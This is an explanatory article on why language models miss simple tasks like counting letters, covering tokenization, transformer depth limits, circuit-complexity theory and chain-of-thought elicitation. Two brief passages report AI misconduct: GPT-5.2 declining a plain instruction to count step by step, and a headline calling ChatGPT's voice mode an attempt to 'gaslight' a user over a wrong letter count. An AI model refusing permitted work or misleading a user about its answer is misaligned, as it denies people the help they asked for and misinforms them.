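# Why language models fail at simple reasoning tasks: task complexity or how the steps are elicited

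## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a question by predicting one piece of text after another. The best of them now contribute to research mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it by working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

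In 2026, chatbots still get questions wrong that a child can answer. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) found that Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above search results, reported P's in the word "Google", and that ChatGPT had trouble counting the N's in the days of the week. OpenAI had announced in April that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry", which chatbots had been getting wrong since 2024. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that ChatGPT still counted only two r's in "cranberry", which has three.

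*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes an odder case from September, a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode correctly spells out "seventeen" letter by letter and then gives the number of e's as three instead of four. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so. That explains part of the puzzle, because the system that proves theorems and the system that miscounts are often different models, or one model in different settings. It is still unclear why the older model could spell the word but failed at the simpler-looking task of counting four letters in it.

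Language models may fail at simple reasoning tasks because the tasks are harder for them than they look. Or they may be able to do the tasks but answer without working through the steps, because nothing in the prompt, the training or the product made them do so. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing something about how a model processes a question and produces an answer.

### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, chunks that are often parts of words, before a language model receives it. The model reads and writes each token as one unit, so it does not receive the individual letters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads "strawberry" as the three tokens "st", "raw" and "berry".

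Language models use tokens instead of single letters to save computation. A model has to run its whole network once for every token it writes, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short answer that would take 25 runs letter by letter but takes 6 with tokens. Giving every word its own token would save more runs, but the vocabulary would become unmanageable, so designers assign tokens to common sequences of letters. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. "Measurement" is a single token, while "organizing" splits into "organ" and "izing".

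A tokenizer can also split the same word in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" with capitals, leading spaces or punctuation, and finds that GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, uses 22 distinct tokens to cover them. A model has to learn from its training text that all these token sequences stand for one word with one spelling.

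Tokenization hides a word's letters from a language model, but the model could still, in principle, count them. Many accounts of the strawberry error leave this out and end with the claim that the model cannot count the letters because it cannot see them. *Understanding LLM Failures*, a theoretical paper from 2026, points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. The paper adds that the vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store a letter count for every token and add the counts up. For "strawberry", the counts are zero for "st", one for "raw" and two for "berry", for a total of three.

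Reading text as tokens makes spelling harder to learn. Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same data, giving one model in each pair extra information about how its tokens are spelled. In the largest pair, with roughly 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this raised accuracy at counting a letter in a word from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. The better model still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, and neither model could spell a single test word backwards, so these tasks require more than access to the letters.

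### The forward pass

The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. Current models have between 12 and more than 100 layers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026); Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

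A language model uses the same number of layers in each forward pass, whether the question is the capital of France or the number of r's on a whole page. An operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so a single pass can hold only a limited chain of dependent operations. Once the model has written a token, however, that token is part of the input to every later pass, so the model can use results it has written down in further steps.

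### Direct answers, written steps and reasoning models

A direct answer is a reply that the model gives without first writing intermediate steps. Written steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, are text that the model produces before its answer and can use as input while it continues. A direct answer may still take several tokens, and so several forward passes, but none of those tokens records intermediate work.

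Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written steps on three open models of modest size. In one condition, the instructions asked for the answer alone and the software cut the reply off after a few dozen tokens (more for programming tasks). In the other, the model had up to 2,048 tokens to write out its steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1 percent with direct answers and 91.1 percent with written steps. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 90.5 percent both ways. Within the benchmarks, the accuracy of direct answers fell as the number of dependent steps in a question rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level. Kurtulush warns that the high direct scores on ARC may partly come from test questions that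 had leaked into the training data, but the arithmetic result does not depend on that.

Until about 2024, a user who wanted written steps usually had to ask for them. A reasoning model is trained to write steps before its answer without being asked, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark, reports that large reasoning models also fail less on tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, though they use an extremely large number of tokens to do so.

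Reasoning training seems to help only when the model can write out its reasoning before answering. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tests models that must decide in one forward pass, comparing versions built on a network trained to reason with versions built on one that was not. On realistic tasks, both models in the larger pair scored 90.1 percent. Many products let the user, the developer or the company's own software turn reasoning off, or send a question to a faster model that does not reason. A user who sees only a chat window may not know which model or setting produced the answer.

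### What "simple" means

In this debate, "simple" means simple for people, which is a poor guide to how many operations a model must perform. A person counting the r's in "strawberry" can see all ten letters and finds the r's too quickly to notice the steps. GPT-4o has to recover the letters of each token from what it learned in training, pick out the r's and keep a running count.

Two tasks that seem equally easy to a person can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) found that models with reasoning turned off could be almost perfect at finding the largest number in a list, but did no better than guessing when deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contained more ones. A single item determines the largest number, whereas the majority can depend on any digit in the string. They prove, for a simplified mathematical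 model of these networks, that the number of written steps needed for the majority task grows in proportion to the length of the string.

Some tasks that are hard for people are also easier for models. Few people could answer the questions in MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, including professional law. Kurtulush's largest model got 82.0 percent of them right with direct answers and 84.4 percent with written steps, presumably because most of these questions require a stored fact rather than a chain of operations. A task's complexity for a model therefore depends on how many dependent steps it takes and how much the model must track along the way, and both have to be worked out for each task.

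### Three explanations and what they predict

A wrong answer to an easy question can come about in at least three ways.

*Inability* means that the model cannot do the task however it is prompted, because it lacks knowledge or an operation that the task requires. For example, a model that never learned how a rare token is spelled cannot count the letters in that token, even if the user asks it to be careful.

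*Unwritten steps* means that the model can do the task only by spreading the work over several forward passes, so it fails when it answers directly.

*Accumulated errors* means that the model can do each step, and may well write every step down, but has a small chance of making a mistake at each one. If that chance is 1 percent and the mistakes are independent, the model completes 10 steps without a mistake about 90 percent of the time and 100 steps about 37 percent of the time. Much of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, is about whether accumulated errors explain the failures on long solutions.

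The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the task the same, or makes the task larger but keeps the prompt the same. "Prompt" here includes settings such as whether reasoning is turned on.

| Explanation | Prompt changes, task stays fixed | Task grows, prompt stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | No wording or setting brings accuracy above guessing | Failure at every size that calls for the missing knowledge or operation |
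| Unwritten steps | Accuracy jumps once the model writes out its steps | Direct answers get worse; answers with written steps hold up |
| Accumulated errors | Written steps help, but errors remain on long tasks | Accuracy falls gradually with the number of steps, even when the model writes them all |

Tomlinson and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the majority task, using strings of 5 to 101 digits, with 500 at each length tested. With reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the strings grew. With reasoning on, at any of three levels, accuracy stayed close to perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to string length. The model was therefore able to solve strings of this size. Accumulated errors would have lowered its accuracy on longer strings with reasoning on, but accuracy did not fall. The remaining explanation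 is that the model failed with reasoning off because it did not write out the steps.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently. Reasoning improved its answers, but its accuracy still fell to about 75 percent on the longer strings, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is closer to what would happen if errors accumulated, although the decline alone cannot show whether the model made mistakes while counting or stopped counting properly at some point.

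The first column of the table is harder to use than it looks because of a further result. Tomlinson and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it in the prompt to count the ones step by step. The model often declined to do so or went straight to a wrong total. Anyone who had tried only that prompt might have concluded that GPT-5.2 cannot do the task, even though changing a setting was enough to bring the ability out. Failure on a prompt is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's ability than success, which proves that the ability is there.

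### The elicitation thesis

Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it has, through wording, examples, settings, splitting the task into parts, or further training. The elicitation thesis holds that many failures on simple tasks are failures of elicitation, and letter counting provides a good argument for it. A language model cannot see the letters in "strawberry", but neither can a person who hears the word, and that person can still spell it from memory and count. Supporters of the thesis argue that language models have learned both skills. Even models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards and were built before the strawberry question became famous, get the count right if the prompt tells them to spell out the word first. They have no tendency to do this unprompted. Nothing in the question indicates that it needs working out, so they answer immediately,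 as they would if asked to name a capital city.

On this view, the model has the knowledge and the user has to supply the method. The thesis covers the many cases in which a model knows a word's spelling, even if it can't count the letters in a single forward pass. It allows that a model may fail on a rare token whatever the prompt, because models learn spellings from training. Conde and colleagues cut GPT-4o's errors at counting r's from about 15 percent of words to under 1 percent by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of extra training on examples of the task. This result gives the thesis some support, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than the same improvement from rewording the prompt would be, because further training can also teach a model something new.

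The word "seventeen" is a difficult case for the thesis. The voice model spelled it aloud several times and still answered three, perhaps because it had already given that answer before it began to spell. Spelling a word out helps only if the model then bases its count on the letters.

The thesis gives a reason why a model answers immediately, but it doesn't explain why an immediate answer should be the wrong number when the network contains both the spelling and the ability to count. To explain that, we have to look at what a single forward pass can compute.

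## What one forward pass can compute and what written steps add

The fixed number of layers in a forward pass limits how many dependent operations the network can do in sequence. It limits the total amount of work much less, because each layer processes every position in the text at once and the network can do independent operations in parallel.

### Four letters and eight swaps

Suppose a model is given the letters A, B, C and D in a row, along with a list of eight swaps that each exchange the letters in two places, and has to give the final order. The state, meaning the information it must carry from one step to the next, is only the current order of the four letters.

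A person would do the swaps one at a time. To do the same in a single forward pass, the network would apply the first swap in one layer, apply the second swap to the new order in the next layer, and so on. Eight swaps would then take at least eight layers, and 1,000 swaps would take at least 1,000 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

The network could get further by working in parallel. It can combine any two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement without knowing the letters' current order. One round of combining turns the eight swaps into four rearrangements, a second turns those into two, and a third leaves one, which the network applies to the starting row. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about ten rounds and a list of a million takes about twenty, so the number of layers needed still grows with the length of the list, but slowly.

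There is an even better shortcut for four letters. The rearrangements of four items break down into simpler parts that a network can track by a kind of counting, so in principle a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length. The rearrangements of five items don't break down this way. Nobody knows how to track five letters through an arbitrarily long list with a fixed number of layers, and most theorists believe it is impossible.

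If the model writes down the order after each swap, it needs none of these shortcuts:

| Places to swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A |
| 1 and 3 | D C B A |
| 2 and 4 | D A B C |
| 1 and 2 | A D B C |
| 3 and 4 | A D C B |
| 1 and 4 | B D C A |

For each line, the model has to find the latest order and the next swap in the text, then apply the swap. This takes about as many layers at the thousandth swap as at the third, and it works for five letters as well as for four. However, the model has to write 1,000 orders for 1,000 swaps, and a mistake in one of them carries over into the later ones.

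### The class TC0

Theorists make this argument precise with circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate turns yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

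Today's language models are transformers, and known results place a transformer's direct answers inside TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the proofs, which construct a small circuit for each calculation within a layer and join these circuits layer by layer. The depth of the whole circuit is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Theorists usually let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to represent a position in the text or a sum over all positions. With fixed precision, the network falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits lack MAJORITY gates and cannot decide whether a long string has more ones than zeros.

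TC0 circuits can add up a long list of numbers, multiply, divide and count. They can also solve the majority task that GPT-5.2 failed with reasoning off, which takes only a single gate. A fixed number of layers therefore cannot be the whole reason for that failure. Probably limited precision also contributes, or training did not lead the network to a method that works.

Tracking five letters is harder. Combining neighbouring swaps puts the task in NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The task is among the hardest in NC1, so if TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, could solve it, the two classes would be equal. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) name other problems that probably lie outside TC0, such as finding out whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network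 to another, or whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent.

Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was still unknown whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Most of the impossibility theorems about direct answers therefore assume that TC0 is smaller than classes such as NC1, as nearly all complexity theorists believe.

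### How many steps buy how much

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks from school mathematics: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. They simplified the arithmetic so that every number fits in one token, and they assumed logarithmic precision and that TC0 differs from NC1. They proved that for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width relative to input length, there is some problem size at which the transformer cannot answer every case directly.

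With written steps, a transformer of constant width can solve both tasks at any size, using five layers for the expressions and four for the equations. Each step does a small part of the calculation and copies the rest. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to "effective depth", the longest possible chain of dependent operations, which grows with the number of tokens written because the model reads back its own output.

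They also trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60 percent accuracy. Models trained on worked solutions learned to produce them and could also solve problems longer than those in their training data.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their proof, each written token records the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention retrieves the next gate's inputs from the text so far, and the small network in the layer computes that gate's output. The theorem holds even with fixed precision, provided that the list of numbers representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It allows a different transformer for each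 input length, so it does not guarantee that one model works at every length.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. The models learned the task when they wrote out steps. Without them, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing a number from one to five.

In that comparison, a model that trains on written steps also gets more information about how to solve the task, which could explain its advantage. The researchers therefore trained a third group of models to predict the partial results at each position, without letting them read those results back before answering. Even with the extra information, these models could not do the task well, so the gain came from being able to build on results already written down.

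This also explains why, in an older experiment, models that wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning did no better than when they answered directly, since the dots hold no partial results. Some newer models do gain a few percentage points on mathematics problems from meaningless filler text, presumably because the extra positions let them do more work in parallel. Filler does not increase the number of operations they can do in sequence.

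Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps relative to the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Any task that needs a fixed number of possible states and one reading of the input, such as tracking five letters |
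| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 (n squared) | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the lower two rows assume an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects, and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that a wide circuit can work through every combination of so few tokens at once and keep the one that fits. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations. A few lines of reasoning therefore add little on a very long input, and a model that tracks 1,000 swaps needs something like 1,000 steps.

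### Counting in a single pass

Counting lies inside TC0, so these theorems do not rule out counting in a direct answer. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) looked for other obstacles in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. They found that a transformer's ability to report how often a given token occurs in a list depends on the vocabulary size m (the number of different tokens that may appear) and the embedding size d (the number of values the network uses to represent each token).

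Counting a token is easy when the list of values representing each token has at least as many places (d) as there are distinct tokens (m), because each distinct token can then have its own place. Attention averages these lists over the whole text, which gives the proportion of the text that each token makes up, and the network reads off the proportion it needs. To turn that proportion into a count, the network also needs information about position or length, because a text and the same text written twice give identical averages.

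If m is larger than d, tokens have to share places and their counts interfere. The network can instead attend only to copies of the token being counted. With four copies, each receives a quarter of the attention, and the network has to convert that quarter back into the count of four. Yehudai and colleagues proved that doing this accurately requires a layer whose width grows with the length of the list, because the fractions for large counts are so close together.

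They also proved a general lower bound on the error for a list of N tokens followed by the token to be counted:

error ≥ N/2 − C·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

R is the maximum size of the embeddings, and C measures how strongly the network can magnify a small difference in its input. The proof compares a list of N copies of the queried token with a list of N copies of a different token, so the correct counts differ by N. But when many tokens share few dimensions, some pair must have nearly identical embeddings, and the network has to magnify that small difference into a difference of N. As the vocabulary grows and d stays fixed, the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. The network can avoid this only with larger weights, which the researchers expect to make the method unstable and hard to learn.

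The formula gives a much weaker limit at realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) is about 335. If C times R were 1, the bound would guarantee an error only on lists longer than about 670 tokens. C is likely to be far larger in a deep network, which would raise that threshold. The bound describes how counting gets harder as the vocabulary grows, a trend Yehudai and colleagues also found in trained models, but it cannot explain a mistake on a short word.

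Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, start from the way people count, adding one at a time. A transformer that counted this way could update its total only when it passed information from one layer to the next, so it could count no higher than its number of layers. This limit does not apply to a transformer that adds up all positions in parallel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weights for this exist, but argue that ordinary training does not find them, or finds versions that fail on longer inputs. Their argument therefore depends on what models learn as well as on depth.

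The researchers add that tokenization can make a model miscount even when it writes out its steps, because it may not know which letters a token contains. To test this, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count a letter in random strings of a's and b's, using 1,000 strings per condition. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters into larger tokens. When the researchers put quotation marks and commas around the letters, each letter became its own token.

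When answering directly, the model correctly counted the a's in 30.1 percent of plain strings of 10 to 20 letters. Written steps alone raised this to 45.7 percent, separating the letters alone raised it to 50.7 percent, and doing both raised it to 96.8 percent. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, only the combination helped much, with accuracy at 56.1 percent compared with less than 8 percent in the other three conditions. Written steps alone lowered accuracy on these longer strings from 6.4 percent to 2.0 percent.

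### Short inputs and long ones

The theorems about depth concern inputs that grow without limit. Feng and colleagues proved that a direct answer must fail at some length, but their proof does not establish whether that length is 20 symbols or 20 million. For any fixed length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. The theorems therefore cannot explain why a model miscounts the r's in a ten-letter word. GPT-4o has to add only three numbers to count them in "strawberry", and Zhang and colleagues themselves think that a model of GPT-4's size has enough layers to count to ten.

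The positive theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Boman (2026) warns in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a proof of what an architecture can compute does not establish what a trained model has learned, nor does a model's failure establish that its architecture makes the task impossible.

The theorems help show how both explanations of simple failures can apply to the same error. The limit on dependent steps is intrinsic to answering directly, because it comes from the architecture and no prompt wording can remove it. The limit can disappear when the same model writes out its steps, but whether the model writes them out depends on the prompt, the training and the settings. If a model loses track of five letters in a long list of swaps, the task may be too complex for one forward pass, and the failure may also be one of elicitation.

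The argument assumes that the model makes use of the steps it writes, which takes separate evidence to establish.

### What recent models do without written steps

Theory does not determine how many steps a trained model can manage in one pass, so researchers have measured it. A common test uses questions that chain facts together, such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The model must answer immediately, so it has to do both lookups inside the network.

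Models can get two-step questions right without doing both lookups, for instance if the two facts appeared together in their training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, on made-up facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one they already knew. A model can therefore do two lookups in sequence in one pass, but whether it succeeds seems to depend on how it learned the facts.

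The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt later tested newer models on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, he reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent and 7 percent correctly, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may well understate what the best ones can do now.

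One extra hop cut Gemini's accuracy almost in half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. The theoretical limit on depth cannot explain this, because three lookups are far fewer than the number of layers in a large model. One possible reason is that a network stores a fact in particular layers. If the layers that hold the second fact come before the point where the network has worked out the first, it cannot use the first to look up the second in the same pass. Writing down "86" would solve the problem, because the next pass starts again from the first layer with the number in its input.

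A network can also gain depth without writing anything if it is a looped model, which runs each token through the same layers several times. In Ouro, an openly available family of looped models, researchers can vary the number of loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) mentions speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped. A looped model could do more dependent operations per token than its number of layers suggests. But if the number of loops is the same for every input, its depth is still fixed, and the TC0 argument still applies.

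## What makes a model write out its steps, and whether it uses them

Written steps help only if the model bases its answer on them. In 2022, whether a model wrote out steps depended mostly on the user's prompt. Today it depends mostly on the model's training and on product settings, some of which the user cannot see.

### Worked examples and a bare instruction

In 2022, a typical prompt put a few example questions before the real one and gave only the answer to each. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the steps leading to each answer. In one of their test questions, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and got the correct answer, 9.

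Eight such examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the GSM8K word problems from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Even the large models gained little or lost accuracy on problems that take a single operation.

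Wei and colleagues, who also ran the older experiment with rows of dots, tried a second control using examples with the working placed after the answer. If steps helped only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge, these examples might have helped too. Accuracy stayed close to that of direct answers, so the model has to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not necessary. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. The table gives the percent accuracy of an OpenAI GPT-3 model on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

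| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with written steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The single sentence helped far more than eight examples without steps, so most of the gain came from the steps and not from seeing similar problems. The sentence also helped with tasks that are trivial for people, such as joining the last letters of four names, where the model's accuracy rose from 0.2 to 57.6 percent. It did not help with commonsense questions.

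One of the larger gains from writing out steps is partly an artefact of how the prompt asked for the answer. On yes-or-no questions about whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone, accuracy rose from 12.8 percent without steps to 91.4 percent with them. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the model must have lost some points at first for giving answers in the wrong form. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asked for the answer, the model scored 53.8 percent without steps and 87.8 percent with them.

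The scores from these experiments are out of date, since much smaller models now do better on GSM8K with written steps. But Kurtulush's comparison on the same problems shows that the gap the 2022 prompts revealed has not closed.

A later experiment supports the elicitation thesis more directly because it did not change the prompt. The software that runs a model often picks the most probable token each time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) had it take other likely tokens instead. The continuations frequently contained written steps, and when they did, the model tended to assign its answer a higher probability. These models could already produce the steps, but the usual way of choosing tokens kept them from appearing.

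### Where written steps help and where they hurt

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that written steps help mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although many researchers after 2022 had assumed they would help with almost any reasoning task. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 1,218 comparisons between written steps and direct answers in 110 of them. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

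The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95 percent of the gain from writing out steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension gained little or nothing, although people would say these require reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues then tested which part of the work written steps improve. They had models turn each GSM8K problem into a short computer program as a plan. The model then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, ordinary software ran the program. Working through the plan in writing helped much more than just having one, and running it as software usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with execution, meaning carrying out steps already decided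 on. The experiment covers short problems in mathematics and logic, where finding a plan is fairly easy, so it does not show whether the same holds when choosing the next step is the hard part.

Writing out steps can also lower accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In one task, the model gets 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern and must decide whether a new string fits. GPT-4o was right 87.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 64.4 percent when it wrote out steps, where guessing would give 50. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0. This compares two different models because the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

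Writing out steps also made all six models tested worse at recognising faces. In a third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the group correctly for 80 percent of the vehicles, and the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right when it answered directly, but 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it often never got them all right, because it kept reasoning from the feature that worked for only most of the vehicles. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers told it to match licence plates.

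Results on the other three tasks were mixed, and some models improved greatly. On one dataset, writing out steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictory statements from 53.2 to 93.9 percent. Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected steps to lower accuracy, so their results do not mean that steps often do. The vehicle task does show that getting a model to write out steps is not enough if the steps follow the wrong method.

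### Reasoning models and what an instruction still adds

Reasoning models write out their steps without being prompted to. OpenAI introduced its o1 models in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1. According to *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), DeepSeek's training rewarded the model for placing its thinking between two markers in the text. This taught the model to write steps by default. Many ordinary chat models have a weaker tendency to do the same. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write steps by default when given a reasoning problem.

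If a model already writes steps, telling it to do so should add little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* by comparing "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They used 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions and asked each one 25 times per condition. Among reasoning models, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9 percent for o3-mini and 3.1 percent for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 percent for Gemini Flash 2.5. Replies took 20 to 80 percent longer. An instruction to answer directly does not switch off built-in reasoning, so the models presumably wrote steps in both conditions.

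Models without built-in reasoning gained more from writing out steps, up to 13.5 percent for Gemini Flash 2.0. But the steps also made some of these models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percent, because it made occasional mistakes on questions that it otherwise answered reliably.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, which tested seven small open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding either the bare instruction or worked examples raised accuracy in 72 percent of cases. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model's accuracy rose from 42.3 percent to 75.6 percent with the instruction and 79.0 percent with examples.

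By default, these small models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of thinking before answering, but on hard problems they could get stuck second-guessing themselves. On an exam from AIME, a mathematics contest, the largest model interrupted itself with words such as "wait" an average of 414 times per problem. Worked examples cut this to fewer than three and raised its accuracy from 10 to 43.3 percent. However, the instruction lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same exam from 36.7 to 3.3 percent. The two sets of results are compatible if prompting helps only when a model's own habit of writing steps is unreliable.

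Recent models still respond strongly in some tests to being told to write out their steps. *Omanic* (2026), which measures accuracy at each step of four-step questions, found that asking GPT-5.2 for written steps raised its accuracy on the fourth step from 53.67 to 77.77 percent. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning and gained about as much, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was using little or no built-in reasoning. But *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that two smaller GPT-5 models consistently wrote worse code when told to reason first. The paper suggests that their training had already taught them to go straight from a clear task description to code, though it did not test this.

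The 2022 finding that weak models gain little also still holds in some cases. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, some of the strongest models without built-in reasoning gained the most from an instruction to reason step by step, while many weaker models improved only slightly.

### Effort settings and routing

Writing out steps takes time and computing power, so companies let customers choose how many the model writes. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, describes the current options. OpenAI's reasoning models have effort settings from "none" to "max", and customers pay for the reasoning tokens. Google's Gemini has a similar control, whose lowest setting minimizes delay and cost.

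The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of model. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, gave 51 models a set of 300 logic puzzles, including sudoku, and required a complete solution in one reply. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33 percent of them, a single puzzle. It solved 2.3 percent at low effort, 9.3 at medium, 20.7 at high and 27.0 at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.3 to 27.3 percent when Waugh turned its reasoning on.

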